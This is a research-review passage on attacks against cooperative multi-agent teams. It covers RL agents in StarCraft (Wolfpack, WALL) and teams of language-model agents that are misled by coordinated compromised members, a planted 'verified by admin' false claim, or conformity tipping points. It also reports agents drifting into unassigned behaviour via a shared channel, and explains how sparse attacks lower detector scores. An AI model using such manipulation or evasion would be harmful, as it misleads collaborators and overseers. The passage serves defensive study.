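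Each strike forces an agent to take the action that lowers the team value $Q_{tot}$ most, with the other agents' actions held fixed. In a QMIX team, $Q_{tot}$ never falls when an individual Q-value rises, so this is the agent's own lowest-valued action, which ROMANCE's attackers also force. The two attacks on such a team therefore differ in which agents they strike and when.

To find the teammates who would respond, the attacker calculates how far the first strike lowers $Q_{tot}$. It then calculates how one learning update in response to that drop would change each teammate's Q-values. It converts the old and new Q-values into probabilities with softmax and picks the teammates whose probabilities change most. A trained team doesn't learn during a battle, so the update serves only to predict who would help. In one replay on MMM, the attacker picked the Medivac healing the first target, a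 soldier moving to guard that target, and two others shooting at its attackers. Choosing the nearest teammates instead missed both the Medivac and the guard.

The planner is a transformer that predicts the states and observations over the coming steps. For each of the next 20 steps, it estimates how much $Q_{tot}$ would fall in total if a Wolfpack attack began then. Softmax turns these 20 totals into probabilities, and the attack starts now with the probability assigned to the current step. A temperature setting controls how strongly the attacker favours the most damaging steps.

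An episode with $K_{WP}$ attacks has a budget of $K = K_{WP} \times (t_{WP} + 1)$ steps. Lee and colleagues used three follow-up steps ($t_{WP} = 3$), so each attack takes four steps. They launched one attack per episode on 3m and 8m, for a budget of four steps, and two on the other maps, for a budget of eight. (Their appendix swaps the budgets for 3m and 3s_vs_3z.) The table gives the win rates of four kinds of QMIX team. It also gives the maximum number of changed actions, $K_{WP}(1 + 3m)$, because a follow-up step can change several actions.

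| Map | Attacked steps | Changed actions, at most | Ordinary | Random training | ROMANCE | WALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 4 | 31% | 57% | 35% | 91% |
| 8m | 4 | 10 | 11% | 40% | 29% | 84% |
| 2s3z | 8 | 14 | 40% | 60% | 62% | 92% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 8 | 84% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 26 | 59% | 68% | 81% | 99% |
| MMM | 8 | 26 | 10% | 64% | 49% | 95% |
| Average | | | 39% | 64% | 59% | 93% |

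WALL is Lee and colleagues' own training method, described below. ROMANCE still helped against Wolfpack, but on average it did slightly worse than training against random attacks, and on 3m it raised the win rate by only 4 points. RAP was about level with ROMANCE. RARL, which trains against a single attacker, did worse on average, at 53%, as did ERNIE, which penalises agents for reacting strongly to small changes in what they see, at 51%.

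Lee and colleagues conclude that Wolfpack is much more damaging than ROMANCE's attackers, which left the ordinary team winning 70% of its battles on average in their tests. They gave both attacks the same number of steps, but Wolfpack can strike several teammates in one follow-up step, so on MMM and 1c3s5z it could change more than three times as many actions. The two attacks could change the same number of actions only on 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where Wolfpack strikes one teammate at each follow-up step. Wolfpack did more damage on 3m, where the ordinary team won 31% of its battles against Wolfpack and 67% against ROMANCE's attackers. It did less damage on 3s_vs_3z, where the team won 84% against Wolfpack and 72% against ROMANCE's attackers.

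ROMANCE's attackers also did far less damage in Lee and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. On 2s3z, with eight actions changed in both papers, the ordinary team won 54% of the time in Lee and colleagues' tests and 27% in the original ones. Either their teams were sturdier or their copies of the attackers were weaker, so the size of Wolfpack's advantage is uncertain.

On 1c3s5z, the ordinary team still won 59% of its battles when Wolfpack changed up to 26 actions, but Hu and Zhang's attack reduced the win rate to zero with about four changes to the Colossus's actions. Wolfpack picks its first target at random, so it starts with the Colossus only one time in nine. A team that survives Wolfpack may therefore still lose to an attack aimed at its most important unit.

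### What makes the attack work, and what WALL adds

Lee and colleagues tested Wolfpack's parts on 8m and MMM, the two maps where the win rates of the ordinary and WALL teams were furthest apart. Choosing follow-up targets by distance weakened the attack, and so did choosing the starting steps at random. Choosing the first agent so as to lower $Q_{tot}$ the most, rather than at random, slightly strengthened the attack in some cases, such as on MMM.

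WALL trains a QMIX team against Wolfpack attacks, starting from an ordinary team. The trained team performed well under attack (see the table), and the training did not lower its win rate without attacks, which was 99%. Against ROMANCE's own attackers, WALL teams won 94% of their battles on average, compared with 88% for ROMANCE teams. WALL teams also won 96% against random attacks. The method worked with two other ways of combining Q-values. Under Wolfpack attacks, WALL raised the average win rate from 44% to 91% for value decomposition networks and from 33% to 93% for QPLEX.

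Replays suggest that the WALL team learned several ways to compensate for attacks. On 8m, with the same Marines under attack, the others spread out to disperse the enemy's fire, and the healthiest moved forward to shield the first target.

Part of WALL's advantage may come from training against more attacks. Lee and colleagues trained it with larger attack budgets than they used in testing, eight steps instead of four on 8m and sixteen instead of eight on MMM. The MMM budget allows up to 52 changed actions per episode. The rival methods kept their original training settings, which for ROMANCE on MMM meant eight changed actions. The attack's structure also seems to matter, because teams trained against the same number of attacks with random steps and random follow-up targets were clearly less robust.

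The attacks used in training can also be too strong. On 8m, performance got worse when Lee and colleagues raised the number of follow-up targets from three to four, and when they raised the number of attacks per episode too far. A team that loses nearly every practice battle has few successes to learn from. Training also worked better when the first target was random than when the attacker chose the most damaging one, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the wider variety of attacks the team then faces. These results count against trying to harden a team simply by training it against the strongest attack available.

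### Attacks the team didn't practise against

Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM, their black-box attack that can target a different agent at each step, on teams trained with ROMANCE. The table compares those teams with ordinary ones. "Fixed agent" refers to the 2020 attack on one agent's observations.

| Map | No attack: ordinary | No attack: ROMANCE | AdapAM: ordinary | AdapAM: ROMANCE | Fixed agent: ordinary | Fixed agent: ROMANCE |
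|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% | 91% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 29% |
| 8m | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 32% | 37% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% | 90% | 22% | 24% | 43% | 38% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% | 84% | 28% | 29% | 47% | 45% |

AdapAM still reduced the ROMANCE teams' win rate to zero on the two smaller maps. On the two large maps they won 24% and 29% of their battles, but the ordinary teams did almost as well, so team size explains that resistance better than hardening does. Hardening raised the win rate by at most 2 points under AdapAM and lowered it by 6 to 10 points when there was no attack.

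This doesn't contradict the doubled budget on 2s3z, because AdapAM attacked one agent at every step. An episode on 8m lasts a few dozen steps, so AdapAM attacked far more often than Yuan and colleagues, who changed only five actions there. AdapAM's attacker had also practised on the team it attacked. Chen and colleagues tested lower attack rates, down to 15% of steps, but reported those results only for ordinary teams. Hardening may therefore protect well against a few attacks but hardly at all when an agent stays compromised for the whole battle.

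WALL has a similar weakness. The attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* splits the team into two groups, hides each from the other, and sometimes forces the smaller group to take actions that carry little information about what the other group is doing. It sharply reduced WALL teams' win rates, but it hides teammates at every step, so it uses a much larger budget than Wolfpack.

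Teams that trained against this attack, with a new random split each episode, held up better against both Wolfpack and ROMANCE's attackers. They also won 88% of their battles on 8m with one of their eight Marines disabled, although a disabled Marine is easier to cover for than one who sabotages the others. When the training attack added misleading values to the same parts of the observations instead of blanking them out, the win rate was 39%.

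In 82,000 experiments on robot, traffic and power-grid teams, Li and colleagues distinguish two abilities that these win rates combine. Robustness is how well a team performs while the interference continues. Resilience is how well it recovers afterwards, which they measure by starting the team in a disturbed state and then leaving it alone. A team can have one without the other. Resilience should matter more against a sparse attack, because most of the episode remains after the last strike.

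They also found that ordinary training settings affect both robustness and resilience. A better combination of settings improved robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average, with no attacker in training. For methods designed for robustness, the same settings produced gains of 66% and 83%. Stopping training early and letting the value network learn faster than the agents both helped, while making all agents share one network could hurt. These tests used mild interference throughout the episode, so the gains may not carry over to a few well-chosen attacks. The results do suggest that hardening methods should be tuned equally carefully before they are compared.

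### Are sparser attacks harder to detect?

A defender who can't train the team to withstand an attack might still notice it and replace the compromised agent. Chen and colleagues' detector of abnormal actions, described earlier, gives some evidence of how well that would work. Across eight tasks, its F1 score was between 0.36 and 0.71 against AdapAM, which alters one agent's observations at a time, and between 0.82 and 0.92 against random noise on every agent's observations.

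The difference doesn't come only from the number of agents. AdapAM's largest change to any observed feature averaged between 0.10 and 0.19, while the all-agent noise was two to three times as large. The three other attacks that target few agents scored in between, from 0.57 to 0.81.

F1 also falls automatically when attacks are rare, because false alarms then make up more of the detector's alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked agent-steps and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. The same detector gets these scores:

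| What the attacker changes | F1 |
|---|---|
| All agents, every step | 0.95 |
| One of 8 agents, every step | 0.69 |
| One of 27 agents, every step | 0.40 |
| One of 8 agents, 4 of 40 steps | 0.18 |

If Chen and colleagues scored individual agent-steps, this effect could explain much of their result. Their detector scored 0.59 against AdapAM with eight Marines and 0.36 with 27, close to the second and third rows. The individual strikes may have been no harder to recognise with 27 Marines than with eight. The attacker still benefits, because a defender who investigates every alarm wastes more effort when fewer of them are real.

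The last row suggests that an attack limited to a few steps would be even harder to detect, but Chen and colleagues give no detector scores for attacks at fewer steps. They compare attacks by the number of agents altered and do not test the effect of timing. A defender may also need to know only that an attack is happening somewhere in the episode. An attack at four steps gives the detector four chances to find it, compared with dozens for a dense attack.

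Detectors can also fail by monitoring the wrong quantity. A monitor that tracks reward would miss Zhu and colleagues' attack on safety limits. They suggest raising an alarm when the safety cost that the team's own networks predict diverges from the actual cost, but they have not tested this.

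## Do teams of language-model agents fail in the same way?

Nearly every team described so far learned to cooperate by trial and error in a simulator. In a team of language-model agents, each member is a large language model that cooperates by reading its instructions and its teammates' messages, then writing its own. Compromised members can make these teams fail too, but the pattern depends largely on how the team combines its members' opinions. Some teams get a little worse with each compromised agent, while others hold up until compromised agents form a majority, and then collapse.

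### Two compromised agents out of five

In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), teams of five agents answer multiple-choice questions. The agents form a tree, so each one reads only its neighbours' answers. After three rounds of discussion they vote, and the most common answer wins. The attacker controls two of the five agents in every round and wants the team to pick a particular wrong answer.

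In the new attack, the two compromised agents coordinate. Before each one replies, a language model judges how persuasive its ally's last message was. If the message was persuasive, the agent endorses it, which makes the wrong answer look like a growing consensus. Otherwise, the agent offers a new argument for the same answer.

The teams got 35.7% of the questions right when the two compromised agents worked separately and 30.3% when they coordinated, averaged over three models and three sets of 400 questions. The largest drop in percentage points was for GPT-5-Nano on general-knowledge questions, where coordination lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 39.25%. The comparison doesn't include an unattacked team, so it measures the added effect of coordination but not how much the two compromised agents lowered accuracy when working separately.

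An attacker controlling two of the five votes got its chosen answer adopted 61% of the time without coordination and 67% with it. The other three agents can outvote the attacker only if they all give the right answer. If one of them switches to the attacker's answer, the attacker has three of the five votes, and if one picks a different wrong answer, the vote is tied two to two.

Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, uses a language model to check every sentence the agents write, corrects the false ones, and leaves suspected agents out of the final vote. They also tested it with each part removed, which helps to show where the damage happens. The figures below are averages over the same nine combinations of model and question set, under the coordinated attack.

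| Defence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Leave suspected agents out of the vote | 42% |
| Correct false sentences during the discussion | 63% |
| Both | 70% |

Correcting the discussion recovered far more than removing the votes, which suggests that most of the harm came from persuasion. But STAR doesn't catch every compromised agent, so excluding all of them would recover more than 12 points.

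An important difference from StarCraft is that a compromised language-model agent can persuade its teammates to make mistakes. Its argument also stays in their record of the conversation, where they may read it again in later rounds. A compromised Marine can waste its own shots or get in its teammates' way, but it can't convince another Marine to shoot at the wrong enemy.

### The fifth vote out of nine

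A majority vote has a tipping point. Suppose nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and the compromised ones always vote for the wrong answer. If every uncompromised agent is right, the team still answers correctly with up to four compromised agents, but a fifth makes it answer wrongly.

The edge softens if the uncompromised agents sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. With $k$ compromised agents, the team needs five correct votes from the other $9-k$, so its chance of being right is

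$$P(k) = \sum_{j=5}^{9-k} \binom{9-k}{j}\, 0.8^{\,j}\; 0.2^{\,9-k-j}$$

| Compromised agents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompromised agents always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Uncompromised agents right 80% of the time | 98% | 94% | 85% | 66% | 33% | 0% |

Mistakes play the same role here as luck did in the toy battle between Marines. Four compromised agents now reduce the team's accuracy by two-thirds, even though they are never a majority.

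When agents talk before voting, persuasion lowers the number of compromised agents needed to make the team lose. If each compromised agent wins over one teammate who would otherwise have been right, three compromised agents produce six wrong votes and the team loses. Counting only the compromised agents therefore overstates how safe the vote is.

### A majority effect without a vote

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found a similar threshold in teams that don't vote. One agent reads the answers and reasoning of five peers once, then answers alone. Ko and colleagues instructed between zero and five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. They tested six models on questions about social bias, hard exam questions and choices between software tools.

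Most of the models lost little accuracy with one or two misleading peers out of five, but their accuracy collapsed with three. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smallest models, declined steadily from the first misleading peer. The more capable models were steadier at first but fell more steeply once most peers were misleading. Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five peers misled it. Replacing the deciding agent with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, did not remove the weakness.

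The deciding agent's response to additional misleading peers also depended on the question. When a bias question gave too little information to support an answer, the agent resisted one or two misleading peers but quickly gave in to three. When the question contained clear evidence, accuracy began to fall with the first misleading peer but declined less steeply as more were added.

The harm an attack does depends on more than the number of compromised agents. A single misleading peer did more damage when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. On bias questions with clear evidence, the longer argument lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about 10 points. Misleading peers that ran on a stronger model also did more harm. An attack on one agent can therefore vary in strength, much as an observation attack can change a little or a lot of what an agent sees.

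### The rule for combining answers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the Wolfpack attack, show in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* how much the team's rules matter. They gave competition mathematics problems to teams of four uncompromised agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three compromised ones. The agents exchanged answers for six rounds. Before the exchange, the uncompromised agents solved every problem.

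Under an existing method, agents favour the answers whose senders report the most confidence. When the compromised agents claimed to be completely certain, the accuracy of the uncompromised agents fell from 100% to 10%. Under Lee, Yun and colleagues' method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores up to three that score lower than its own. With the same three compromised agents, accuracy fell only to 93%. Three out of seven exceeds the Byzantine limit, but these agents can check a mathematical answer themselves, unlike a general who receives a relayed order.

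They also varied the number of compromised agents from one to three, on easier problems and with weaker models. With their own method and every agent connected to every other, the majority of the uncompromised agents was right on 87% of the problems with one compromised agent, 83% with two and 93% with three. This is weak evidence that the number of compromised agents doesn't matter, because there were only 30 problems and each extra compromised agent replaced a weaker uncompromised one. The compromised agents also only repeated a weak model's answers with false confidence, so the replacement did the team little harm.

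Agents that have nothing to check are more fragile. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), eight uncompromised agents each start with a number between 0 and 50 and have 50 rounds to agree on any one of their starting numbers. Every agent reads every other agent's proposal, and the game ends when two-thirds of all the agents vote to stop. Berdoz and colleagues added one to four compromised agents and ran each case 25 times with the model Qwen3-14B.

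One compromised agent was enough to make agreement collapse, so if this team has a tipping point, it comes at the first agent. The teams mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. The stopping rule alone doesn't explain this, because even with four compromised agents in a team of 12, the other eight make up the two-thirds needed to end the game. The compromised agents seem to have won by keeping the others from settling on one value.

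These teams often failed to reach a valid agreement even with no compromised agents. In groups of four to sixteen, Qwen3-14B agents succeeded in 75% of runs when the instructions did not mention malicious agents and in 59% when the instructions warned that some might be present.

### Corrupting only some of an agent's messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, ran the test closest to a sparse attack on a working team. Six existing systems of two to five agents, each with one faulty member, wrote short Python programs. A separate language model inserted errors into a fifth of the lines in some of the faulty agent's messages, and the researchers varied the share of messages it corrupted.

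| Share of the faulty agent's messages corrupted | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked, average of six systems | 65% | 61% | 53% | 48% | 39% |

(One table in the paper gives 48% as the last average, but its entries average 39%.) The decline is gradual, at 4 to 8 points for each extra fifth of the messages. In the three-agent system Self-collaboration, corrupting a fifth of one agent's messages lowered the success rate from 76% to 68%. That is about 7% of all messages if the agents wrote equally often. Learned attackers in StarCraft did far more damage with a smaller share of agent-steps, but Huang and colleagues' method picked messages at random.

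Corrupted messages sometimes helped. One of the six systems, MetaGPT, did slightly better with a fifth of the messages corrupted (52%) than with none (50%). Huang and colleagues found cases in which an obvious inserted error led a teammate to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older bug. Errors were more dangerous when a comment claimed that the bug had been corrected, and agents in all six systems accepted faulty code with such comments.

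The harm done by a faulty agent depended strongly on how the team communicated. Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent in each of three kinds of team and tested them on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Teams that work as a chain, with each agent passing its result to the next, lost 24 points on average. Teams of equals that discuss with one another lost 11. Teams in which a leader compares several members' work lost 6, probably because the leader sees an alternative to the faulty answer.

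They added a second faulty agent in only one test, on 50 mathematics questions with a team of four. The team got 28% right with no faulty agent and 20% when the agent that solves the problems was faulty. Making the critic faulty too lowered the score to 14%, and making the planner faulty instead of the critic lowered it to 12%, a difference of one question. Another method rewrote the agents' instructions so that they produced errors themselves. With this method, the team got 16% right when only the solver was faulty, 14% when the critic was faulty too, and 2% when the planner was faulty instead of the critic. The damage from a second compromised agent can depend on its role, as it did with the units on a mixed StarCraft team.

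### Committed minorities

The clearest tipping points come from larger populations that have no task except to agree. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language-model agents played a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues ran with people. The committed group that made everyone switch to its name ranged from 2% of the population with one model to 67% with another.

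*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that the threshold varies even for a single model. They combined simulations with a mathematical model of very large populations and measured the threshold for every pair of words. In a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3% could switch the population from one word to another, but switching it back took more than 63%.

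Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that the influence of compromised agents grew gradually with their number in a similar game. Twelve agents meet in random pairs and decide whether to escalate a security alert or dismiss it. They score points for making the same choice as their partner. With two, four and five compromised agents that always dismissed the alert, the others dismissed it with average probabilities of 61%, 66% and 68%. Each extra compromised agent added about 2.6 percentage points.

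Their model helps to explain why some populations tip and others slide. Let $m$ be the rate at which uncompromised agents dismiss the alert. With $k$ compromised agents out of $N$, an agent sees its partners dismiss at the rate

$$\phi = \frac{(N-k)\,m + k}{N}$$

Each agent remembers its last five meetings. If $g(d)$ is its probability of dismissing after seeing $d$ dismissals, the uncompromised agents' next rate is

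$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d}\, \phi^d (1-\phi)^{5-d}\, g(d)$$

The population settles where $F(m) = m$. A sudden jump requires at least two such resting points, which is possible only if the slope of $F$ exceeds 1 somewhere. Magistrali and Shani estimated $g$ from populations without an attacker and calculated that the slope of $F$ is at most 0.904. With that slope, there is only one resting point, and it moves smoothly as $k$ grows. However, the uncertainty range extends above 1, so the estimate doesn't rule out a sudden jump. Agents in the naming game probably copy one another more strongly, which would raise the slope above 1.

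### Spread without an attacker

In all these experiments, someone chose the bad agents and made them misbehave. Unwanted behaviour can also spread between agents that no attacker has compromised. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were supposed to work separately found a shared channel, developed their own conventions within hours, and within days settled on doing something nobody had assigned them.

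Interaction alone can also shift a team's decisions. Magistrali and Shani compared two nearly identical alerts, which a lone agent dismissed 39% and 34% of the time. In populations with no compromised agents, the dismissal rates ended up 28 points apart, with the order reversed. A damage curve for such a team has to start from the unattacked team's score, because a single agent's score may be very different.

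### Limiting both agents and rounds

Several studies have limited both the number of compromised agents and how long they act. Magistrali and Shani started with six compromised agents out of twelve and replaced them with new, uncompromised ones after 5 or 30 rounds. In both cases, the population's average behaviour returned close to its original level. Agents remember only their last five meetings, so they forget old dismissals, and the pressure has to continue for the effect to last.

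In the naming game, temporary pressure can be enough, because a population that has moved far enough completes the switch by itself. The timing of that pressure matters, as it did for the attacker who had to strike at B before C. In one case from Flint and colleagues' model, replacing a word directly took a committed group of 17% of the population. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third word and then changing to its real target. If it changed too early, the population kept the original word, and if it changed too late, the population adopted the third word.

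*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an even smaller attack, a single false claim planted once. The attacker adds phrases such as "verified by admin" to the claim and targets an agent that summarises others' work or makes the final decision. The attacker always plants the claim at the first step, so that as many later messages as possible can build on it.

None of these studies trains an attacker to defeat a working team with few strikes, as Hu and Zhang did in StarCraft. Huang and colleagues attack randomly chosen messages, *From Spark to Fire* fixes the moment of attack in advance, and Flint and colleagues' agents have no task they could fail. The smallest attack that can defeat a language-model team is therefore still unknown.
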